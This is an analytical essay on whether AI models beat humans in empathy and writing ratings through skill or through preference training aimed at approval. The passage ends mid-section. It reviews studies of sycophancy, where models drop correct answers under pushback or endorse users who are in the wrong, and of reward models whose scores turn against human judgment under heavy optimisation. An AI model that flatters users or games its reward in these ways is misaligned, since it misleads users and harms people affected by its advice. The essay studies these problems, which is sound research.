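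An empathic chatbot could be judged by how accurately it identifies what a person is afraid of, or by how the person is doing a week later. Preference training gives it less information about either than a doctor gets in practice, because a doctor sometimes sees a patient come back worse, while an annotator typically compares two answers and moves on. A reply that pleases now and does harm later can therefore earn a high reward. Human careers can have the same problem, as when a novelist repeats a formula because it sells. The same concern applies to any learner whose feedback is mostly immediate approval.

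### What would make a rating a measure

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a test needs construct validation whenever researchers have no fully adequate criterion for the quality it is supposed to measure. Their example is psychiatrists rating patients for "compulsive rigidity". The ratings are fallible evidence of the trait, because the term is not meant to refer to the impression a patient makes on psychiatrists. Ratings of empathy are also fallible evidence unless researchers define empathy as the impression a reply makes. That definition would make the ratings valid almost automatically, but "AI is more empathic" would then mean only that readers reported a more favorable impression.

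Approval can be the right place to start even if it is not the final standard. Cronbach and Meehl use the history of temperature measurement as an analogy. People first judged heat by touch. Thermometers roughly agreed with touch, but they gave more consistent readings and revealed regular laws, and scientists eventually trusted them over touch. Ratings of empathy could likewise help researchers find better measures, which they could then use to correct the ratings.

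Samuel Messick later argued that a score can fail by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure, or by varying with something irrelevant. Scores from a single question about bedside manner may do both, by leaving out whether the reply shows a correct understanding of the patient and by rising with the reply's length. Denny Borsboom and his coauthors argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By that standard, recipients' ratings could be a good measure of feeling understood, since the feeling plausibly causes the rating, while a bystander's rating depends on a guess about that feeling.

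Correlations can put rough limits on how much of a score reflects what it is meant to measure. Suppose empathy ratings correlate 0.40 with word count, and length is no part of empathy. Squaring 0.40 gives 16%, so at least that much of the reliable variation in ratings is irrelevant. If the ratings also correlate 0.60 with recipients' reports of feeling understood, the same calculation suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant part would then lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl, who use the same two correlations in an example about creativity, call the lower limit tentative because something irrelevant might influence both measures.

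Even a highly valid rating could be misleading when used to compare AI with people. If half the replies come from each source, the pooled gap of 0.87 standard deviations in Howcroft and colleagues' review accounts for only about 16% of the total variation in scores. An irrelevant feature that accounts for 16% of the variation could therefore produce the whole gap if it separated AI replies from human ones almost perfectly. The pooled gap in Gueorguieva and colleagues' review is smaller, at 0.54, and accounts for about 7% of the variation, so the same feature could produce it with a less complete separation.

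Cronbach and Meehl describe studies that measured people's empathy by how well they predicted the questionnaire answers of someone they had observed briefly. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how they perceived people in general, so the scores were not evidence of sensitivity to a particular person. A chatbot could similarly earn high ratings with a warm formula that suits almost anyone. Researchers could test for this by swapping replies between people with similar problems. If the ratings barely fell, the replies had not shown much understanding of the individual.

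Such checks are uncommon. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and 14 of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review used unvalidated measures of empathy. The right checks also depend on the purpose. Schaich Borg and Read, in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, argue that different applications need different combinations of the capabilities associated with empathy. Researchers who define empathy differently can reasonably disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a rating is valid.

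### Comforting someone who is in the wrong

Suppose a man writes that he secretly read his girlfriend's messages and found nothing. She caught him and has gone to stay with her sister. He feels humiliated and insists anyone would have looked. An endorsing reply says his suspicion was natural and she is overreacting. A blunt reply says he violated her privacy and should apologize. A kind but candid reply acknowledges how painful the situation must be, then says he broke her trust and could start by admitting it to her.

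If empathy means whatever makes the man feel best when he first reads a reply, the endorsing reply is probably the most empathic. But Inzlicht and colleagues warn that unconditional empathy can enable harmful behavior, such as exploiting people in close relationships, and that empathy needs moral discernment to be constructive. Some of the harm from the endorsing reply would fall on the girlfriend, who doesn't get to rate it.

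Defenders can answer that the candid reply can also validate the man, since validation doesn't mean approval of everything a person does. Reis describes it as the feeling that a partner sees value and meaning in one's attributes and aspirations. Defenders can also appeal to the man's judgment a month later, when he may be glad that someone was honest with him. Both answers are reasonable, but both allow that his first rating could be mistaken. Defenders who give them therefore agree with the critics that readers' approval of a reply can differ from its quality. The two sides still disagree about how often this happens and how much it affects the scores.

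Comfort may help people accept correction, which is a problem for critics who might regard correction as the substance of a good reply and comfort as an extra. In *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, written for Science Trends, Reis describes three experiments in which he and his colleagues led some participants to feel understood and valued by people close to them, for instance by asking them to recall a time when someone had been responsive. These participants inflated their own qualities less, claimed less credit for household chores, and were less inclined to think they had known the right answer all along. In a two-week diary study, students also reported being more open to opposing views on days when they felt understood.

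According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early attempts to make people aware of their intellectual limitations seemed to make them defensive, but showing them their mistakes may work better if they can also affirm that it is all right to be wrong.

This evidence favors the candid reply over the blunt one. It doesn't support the endorsing reply, since nobody in the experiments was told they were right when they were wrong. Reis's participants were also thinking about people they knew, not a chatbot or a stranger.

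### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

A rating of a text may also miss something people want from its writer. Wenger and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, tested this in four studies by letting participants choose the source of the empathy they received.

In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they chose between a deck of cards labeled "HUMAN" and one labeled "AI", then read and rated a reply from that source. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. They later received replies to one or two of them, written by another online participant or by GPT-4o, depending on their choice.

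| Participants and situations | Writers of the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 online participants, imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students, imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students, imagined | Crisis responders and highly rated online writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 online participants, their own | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

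The first lead is for a combined score of reply quality, and the others are for empathy. The AI's replies also made participants feel more heard. Participants moderately preferred human replies, but about a quarter of those in the first and last studies chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, probably because the human writers were better.

The choices and the ratings don't contradict each other, because participants chose a source before seeing its reply and rated the reply after reading it. Their preference for humans doesn't show that they would have rejected the AI's text after reading it, and may reflect low expectations or a general aversion to algorithms. Participants in the first three studies had 16 or 20 turns to revise their expectations, but the averages don't show whether they did. Participants also rated only replies from sources they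 had chosen, so the AI was rated only when someone was willing to hear from it. But every reply was truthfully labeled, so ignorance of the source cannot explain the AI's higher ratings.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that genuine human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that automation weakens this signal. That would give people a reason to care whether a human wrote a reply. Asking them whether the reply is compassionate wouldn't measure those expectations. The human writers in these experiments were strangers whom participants had no reason to expect to meet again, so the account would apply only if participants responded out of habits formed in ordinary relationships.

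The participants' views on effort are harder for defenders to explain. In all four studies, they thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies, and they gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to take more effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were human, or may not have considered that empathy takes it no effort. If they believed the AI had made an effort, some of their approval depended on a false belief.

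The studies support using ratings to judge how people react to a reply they have read. They give much less support to using ratings to predict where people will look for comfort, or to conclude that a better-rated reply gives people everything they wanted from a person.

### Where the two views part

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "empathy" should mean, which evidence can't settle. Showing that preference training causes the models' advantage wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because defenders already accept that a model can learn a skill from feedback. But the two views imply different answers to several factual questions, and the correct answers may differ between empathy and fiction.

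| Question | If the wins mostly measure optimization for approval | If pleasing readers is mostly the skill |
|---|---|---|
| What does preference training improve? | Ratings much more than other signs of the same quality | Ratings and the other signs together |
| Does the advantage depend on raters sharing the annotators' tastes? | It shrinks among raters with different tastes | It holds across a wide range of readers |
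| How much of the advantage remains at equal length and with similar formatting? | Little | Most of it |
| How do raters treat validation when the person is in the wrong? | They score endorsement as empathy | They prefer replies that comfort without endorsing |
| Do better-rated replies leave recipients better off? | Rarely, or only for a short time | Usually, and the benefit lasts |
| Do rereading and practice change readers' preferences? | The models lose much of their lead | The models keep most of their lead |

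## Whether preference training causes the advantage

The cleanest test of whether preference training makes models win would be to give the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model the same task and compare each version's output with the same human texts. If only the preference-trained version wins, preference training caused the win. If an earlier version also wins, something else is the cause, perhaps what the base model learned from its training text or the poor quality of the human texts.

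### A test with Reddit summaries

The closest study to this test predates ChatGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They collected about 123,000 posts whose writers had included a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), a summary of a line or two. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships and dating.

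They made SFT models by training language models to imitate the posters' summaries. They also hired labelers to choose the better of two summaries, trained reward models on about 65,000 of these choices, and used reinforcement learning to increase the SFT models' rewards. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own.

A preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) won 61% of these comparisons, while an SFT model ten times as large won 43%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these win rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.45 and −0.28, a difference of about 0.73 in favor of preference training, even though the preference-trained model was far smaller. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

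The effect also varied with the amount of optimization. Labelers judged the summaries better after light optimization against an early reward model, but worse after heavy optimization. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices, so the scoring gap also appears when real people are the judges.

Length explains some of the gain, because the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the winner of each comparison from the source of the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to calculate win rates at equal length. The adjusted win rates were about five percentage points lower, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model's was about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the SFT model of the same size. The reward models also favored length more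 than people did. When labelers improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

The improvement went beyond length, though. Labelers also scored the summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the preference-trained models beat the SFT models on all three, especially coverage. Readers can check accuracy and coverage against the post, so gains in them are harder to dismiss as merely pleasing the reader than gains in warmth or elegance would be.

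The human summaries were a weak baseline. The posters wrote them for other forum users, without pay and without the instructions that labelers later used to judge them. One man wrote that he was about to go on his first ever date, although he had once had a girlfriend for three years without really dating. His own summary misleadingly called it a first date after three years in a relationship, while the preference-trained model's summary called it his first ever date. Labelers gave the top score for overall quality to 23% of the posters' summaries and 45% of the larger preference-trained model's.

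This weakness also makes the comparison with SFT less fair. The SFT models learned to imitate the posters, so they had little chance of beating them, and their 43% win rate is about what one would expect from slightly imperfect imitators. Preference training, by contrast, used thousands of hours of labelers' work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have spent similar hours writing good summaries for the SFT models to imitate, which they could not afford. Their experiment therefore shows that preference training can turn a loss into a win, but not that it works better than training on equally careful examples.

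### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have compared the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model with competent human writers, in either empathy or creative prose. Several studies have made parts of this comparison.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same training to whole books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. The preference-trained version clearly beat the version trained only to imitate, but it matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. Preference training raised approval here, but the model still lost to human writers because the task was hard and their summaries were much better.

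In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared assistants with stronger writers than Reddit posters. They hired freelancers with good records on Upwork to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Crowdworkers then compared the writers' final replies with replies from two preference-trained assistants. They preferred the assistant trained to be helpful and harmless 56% of the time, and the one trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

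These wins are much narrower than ChatGPT's against physicians on Reddit, where it won 78.6% of comparisons. Even so, Bai and colleagues advise caution because many of the writers' questions were "softball questions" that a model could easily answer well. They also think overfitting to their own reward model may largely explain why it typically scored the assistants' replies above the writers'. The study can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the assistants had no ordinary SFT stage and the researchers didn't compare the starting model with the writers.

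Two studies of writing compare versions of the same model. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained small models to write greetings and found that adding a reward model and reinforcement learning to SFT raised the share of good results by 5.8% in a human evaluation. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning did better than its SFT version on 47 of 166 writing tasks, worse on 13 and about the same on 106, which is a win rate of 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Both results fit the claim that optimization raises approval for writing, but the gains are modest, and neither comparison shows whether the earlier version would have lost to a person.

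Results for base models depend heavily on how researchers prompt them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate news summaries by ten models for faithfulness to the article, coherence and relevance. The largest GPT-3 base model often ignored a plain request for a summary. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its summaries averaged 2.65 out of 5 for coherence, while those from an instruction-tuned version, further trained to follow requests, averaged 4.15.

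With five example summaries in the prompt, the base model's coherence score rose to 3.95. The model then outscored the human-written reference summaries on all three measures, both for these articles and for a second set from the BBC. A model with no preference training can therefore beat human-written texts if those texts are weak enough and the prompt makes the task clear.

Preference training may or may not explain the instruction-tuned model's remaining lead. Zhang and colleagues did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained the model. They listed human feedback as one possible reason for its success, along with better example summaries and training on many different tasks.

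### Hurried and unpaid human writers

A model's margin of victory over human writers depends as much on their texts as on its own. If the people wrote in a hurry or for a different purpose, the model could win by a wide margin even with little benefit from preference training.

News summaries illustrate the problem. The standard reference summaries for CNN and Daily Mail articles are the bullet-point highlights beside the articles. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues still found that their labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to these highlights. They examined 20 cases in which the preference was especially strong. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because the website's readers would already have seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article.

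Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the human writers do the task properly. They recruited six freelancers, chose them partly through a trial round, and paid them $4 for each summary, which took 12 to 15 minutes. They then had crowdworkers rate a sample of the new summaries:

| Source of the summary | Faithful to the article | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Relevance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News websites | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
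| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Paid freelancers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |

The model scored 0.67 points higher than the websites' summaries for coherence and 0.95 higher for relevance. Compared with the freelancers' summaries, it scored 0.13 lower for coherence and 0.14 higher for relevance. The model was the same in both comparisons, so it lost nearly all of its lead on these two scales because the human texts were better.

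In a separate blind comparison, hired annotators chose the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally often. Both sets averaged a little over 50 words. The annotators agreed with one another barely more often than chance, so the even result came from their different tastes, not from a shared view that the summaries were equally good.

One of these annotators had also written summaries for the study. Like the other freelancers, this person mostly paraphrased when writing, but as a judge preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, though these copied far more from the articles. People evidently don't always write the way they like others to write. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that learning from human feedback might exploit this difference, since SFT on human examples teaches a model how people write and preference training teaches it what they choose. If they are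 right, preference training could give a model a real advantage even over writers who are trying hard.

The volunteer physicians in Ayers and colleagues' study were more like the Reddit posters than the paid freelancers, so part of ChatGPT's margin over them probably came from how little they wrote and why they wrote it. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, too, the AI's lead in ratings was much smaller when the human replies came from crisis responders and highly rated online writers.

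Low effort can't explain every result, however, since Gueorguieva and colleagues' paid freelancers also lost to the models on empathy. A summary has a clear goal, which a careful, competent freelancer can meet in fifteen minutes. Matching a model's reply to a distressed stranger may be harder.

In fiction, the effects of the human writers' motivation and the models' training are similarly hard to separate. *The Unlikely Duel* (2024), a blind comparison of short stories, used five creative writing students who volunteered and 12 instruction-tuned models. The students may have tried hard without pay because they were interested in writing, but a design like this can't show how a base model or paid professionals would have done.

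Haste and preference training may also affect the same features of a text. A physician with one minute to reply will probably give the medical advice and leave out the sentence acknowledging the patient's fear, while nothing would lead a preference-trained model to omit it. A study could separate the two causes by paying physicians to write careful replies and comparing these with replies from a model with and without preference training. Without such a study, a model's win over hurried volunteers is reasonable evidence that people prefer its replies to those they get on a forum, but weak evidence that they would prefer them to a physician's careful replies.

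### Sycophancy and the preferences of annotators

Win rates can show that preference training raises approval without showing which traits cause the increase. Critics often cite sycophancy, which they attribute to annotators' preference for agreement.

This account of sycophancy is widespread, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). It owes much to a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined and reported that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' ratings, seemed to confirm the account.

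Cheng and colleagues provided more evidence in the paper that introduced ELEPHANT, a test of whether models protect a user's self-image too much. In four preference datasets, preferred answers showed more of this social sycophancy than rejected ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the differences were statistically significant but small.

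These findings make it plausible that preference training increases sycophancy, but they don't measure the increase. A dataset can favor agreement without changing a model that already agrees with almost everyone. The GPT-4o case comes closer to measuring the effect, since the model's behavior changed after the reward did. But it was a single, uncontrolled product update, and the model it replaced had already been through preference training. The case therefore shows that a badly chosen reward can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much preference training usually adds.

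### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang and colleagues measured the increase directly. They used three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each copy took three tests:

- **SycEval** gives the model questions in mathematics and medicine, then has a simulated user dispute its answers. The score is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
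- **The Perez test** has a user describe their background and beliefs, then ask for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. The score is the rate at which the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** uses requests for advice and statements that rest on doubtful assumptions. The score is the average rate at which the model validates the user's emotions, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

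AI judges scored the answers. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-trained | Change from SFT, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
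| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. The SFT version's score was always at least 92% of the preference-trained version's. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

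The 92% figure makes preference training look slightly less important than it was, because it includes the sycophancy that was already in the base model. Tülu 3's score on the Perez test rose by 19.9 points between the base and preference-trained versions. Preference training contributed 7.2 of those points, or 36%. But this was the largest effect preference training had in any of the nine cases.

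The ELEPHANT scores are the most relevant to studies of empathy. SFT raised them by 27 to 35 points, and preference training then changed them by no more than 4 points. ELEPHANT counts emotional validation in answers to ordinary requests for advice, where it may be appropriate, so part of the rise may be warmth rather than flattery. Before preference training began, these three models already had much of the manner that empathy raters are likely to reward.

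Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one not, and took the average difference between the two as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the model's activity generally made its answers more sycophantic, though the effect on OLMo 3 was very small. They could then score each training dataset by how strongly it activated the direction.

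SFT data and preference data had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. In the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones for all three models. Annotation therefore favored the sycophancy direction, though the effect on behavior was small and inconsistent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are only suggestive evidence about causes.

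### What the stage-by-stage results leave open

Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its SFT version. This need not contradict these results, because their covariance result allows a trait to increase or decrease, or to change little if it is already very common. SmolLM3 sided with the user 92% of the time after SFT, so preference training had little room to increase that.

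The three open models were also trained differently from the early ChatGPT models, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. The preference stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method for SmolLM3. All three are small by current standards, and Yang and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger models or other model families, which include the models that beat physicians.

A more basic limitation is that Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy, not whether people preferred the later versions' answers. Preference training could have made those answers clearer, better organized or more accurate while leaving sycophancy unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues' results show that approval can rise without a change in sycophancy. Preference training raised their summarizers' win rate, even though a model summarizing someone else's post has no opportunity to agree with the labeler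 who judges it.

SFT may also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. Yang and colleagues report that frontier models generated a sizable share of the SFT examples for the open models, and those frontier models had been through preference training. An open model that imitates their answers could pick up a style that annotators had rewarded. Anyone comparing its SFT and preference-trained versions would then credit SFT with an effect that began with annotators' preferences.

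In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that the Stanford Human Preferences datasets activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT data or the preference data. This weakens the idea that human preference data are especially sycophantic. It doesn't rule out the indirect route, because the frontier models' answers could have become more sycophantic through optimization on different data.

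The indirect route was probably less important for GPT-3.5, the model in Ayers and colleagues' study. According to Lambert, people were the only source of good answers in the early years of RLHF, so developers had few preference-trained models to imitate. The three open models are therefore an imperfect guide to how ChatGPT got its style in 2022. Comparing GPT-3.5's own SFT and preference-trained versions would be much more informative.

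Critics can also accept that SFT is the main source of sycophancy and still discount the wins. A model that learned in SFT to validate whatever people tell it will still score too high if raters count this as empathy. The fault would then lie with the examples developers chose, not with annotators' choices between answers. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that developers' selection of data may matter more than human preferences.

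### How strongly annotators prefer agreement

Agreement isn't always a fault, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta distinguished inappropriate agreement from other agreement. They count agreement as inappropriate when a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated how agreeable each answer was. On a set of 299 answers, the grader's verdicts matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

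They applied the grader to three sets of human preference data. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The researchers counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative and how often it was less so:

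| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people modestly preferred the more agreeable answer, choosing it about 59% of the time when the two answers differed in agreeableness. In Community Alignment, they chose it about 52% of the time.

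Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasize that the margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For example, when users made valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. An important exception was invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This category would include the man who read his girlfriend's messages and insists that anyone would have looked. It is also close to the subject of many studies of empathy.

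Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so the 23.4 points fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favor agreement more when they wrote the prompt. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to annotators, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A modest preference can still have a large effect if a developer optimizes hard enough. A 59% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. If agreeable answers had that advantage and made up half of a model's answers before training, the ideal reweighting would raise their share to 59% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 5. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the three open models did not shift nearly that much.

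AI judges can also introduce agreement into the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a catalog of about 3,600 values and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they wrote one grading rubric that emphasized it and another that suppressed it, then used the rubrics as rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model.

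After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasized rubrics showed inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed ones, and were 0.17 points more agreeable on a scale from 0 to 6. The effect was consistent but small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. A developer who asks an AI judge to reward empathy may therefore get slightly more unwarranted agreement, but the increase in this experiment was far too small to explain margins like those in the studies of physicians.

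## Whether training annotators and study raters share the same tastes

Preference training makes a model's replies more appealing to the annotators whose judgments it uses. The raters in a blind study are different people, such as the five clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for Ayers and colleagues. If annotators and raters have different tastes, training should help a model much less with the raters than it did with the annotators, and critics would need another explanation for its wins.

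### Four kinds of overlap

Annotators and raters can overlap in four ways. They can be the same people, or different people who found the work through the same labor platform, such as Upwork. They can follow similar instructions, such as to pick the more helpful answer. They can also have similar tastes, so that they choose the same answers even if they have nothing else in common.

Study raters only need tastes similar to the annotators' for the gains from training to carry over. A nurse who has never labeled any data will still prefer the trained model's replies if she likes what the annotators liked. Other kinds of overlap between the two groups make similar choices more likely but don't guarantee them. For example, OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person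 could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other in the evaluation.

The covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues use for sycophancy shows how much similar tastes matter. It works for any bounded score an answer can receive, including a(y), the average approval that a study's raters would give answer y. When β is small, the weight exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula reduces to

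$$\text{gain in raters' approval} \approx \beta \times \text{Cov}(a, r)$$

Here r is the training reward, and the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. If a and r both have a standard deviation of 1 across those answers, their covariance equals their correlation. At β = 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 gives a gain of 0.45 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.15. Raters with the weaker correlation would still like the trained model more than the starting model, but their gain would be a third as large as in the 0.9 case. If the correlation were negative, raters would like the trained model less.

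The reward is an imperfect estimate of the annotators' approval, which further lowers its correlation with the raters' approval. Suppose the reward correlates 0.8 with the annotators' approval, and the annotators' approval correlates 0.9 with the raters' approval. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to the raters' tastes, the reward correlates 0.72 with the raters' approval, and the gain is 0.36.

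Training annotators' and study raters' judgments might correlate highly because both groups recognize kindness, or because both are impressed by long replies. An AI advantage that persisted among very different readers would rule out the peculiar tastes of a few dozen annotators as the cause, but not a bias that most people share. If the advantage disappeared when different raters judged the same replies, the result would be easier to interpret, because only the raters' tastes would have changed.

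### InstructGPT's annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). These contractors wrote example answers, ranked the model's answers and carried out the main evaluations, so many of the annotators and raters were the same people.

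Ouyang and colleagues gave candidate annotators a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers measured how often these judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but made the final selection subjectively. Selecting for agreement brings some of the researchers' taste into the data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they also wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room.

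Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

Pairs of training annotators agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is noise, so the disagreement rate overstates how often their tastes differed. In earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on a subset of the data, while the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. Two groups can therefore have similar tastes on average even though individuals within each group often disagree.

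Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a second group of annotators, who came from the same vendors but had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. The researchers also divided the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The reward models were right 69.6% of the time for the held-out annotators, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward models lost only about an eighth of their advantage over guessing when predicting new people's choices.

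Using the same people as annotators and raters therefore made little difference here. But the new annotators came from the same labor market as the training annotators. The original GPT-3 was also a weak baseline that often failed to follow the request, so people with quite different tastes could all have preferred InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need more study.

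*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it. A good score would show that the model satisfied those labelers, but it might have done so by exploiting quirks of the labeling process. The researchers' own tastes also differed from their labelers'. When choosing the best of four summaries, they agreed with the labelers 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

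Annotators' instructions can also affect a model's style. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. A rater without that instruction might find the answer evasive.

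### Annotators and raters since InstructGPT

Much less is known about the annotators behind newer assistants. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent sets of human preferences released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

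Ordinary users also supply preferences, because chatbot companies sometimes show them two answers and ask which is better. The companies may use these choices for training or only to compare versions. A person rating a chatbot in an empathy study could therefore have helped train it without ever working as an annotator.

The raters in the empathy studies included clinicians, students and adults recruited online. Developers and researchers both hire people online, so some of the online raters may have come from the same platforms as the annotators. This is an inference, and a particularly weak one for the clinicians in Ayers and colleagues' study.

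Similar instructions are easier to document than shared tastes. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. Ruben and colleagues similarly asked their participants to imagine being the patient.

Annotators and raters may not share the same tastes, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a preference for agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena that nearly disappeared in Community Alignment, though the datasets differed in more than the people who took part.

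### Chatbot Arena as both training ground and test

Chatbot Arena is the clearest case of the same people both shaping and ranking models. The site, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn visitors' votes into scores. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026.

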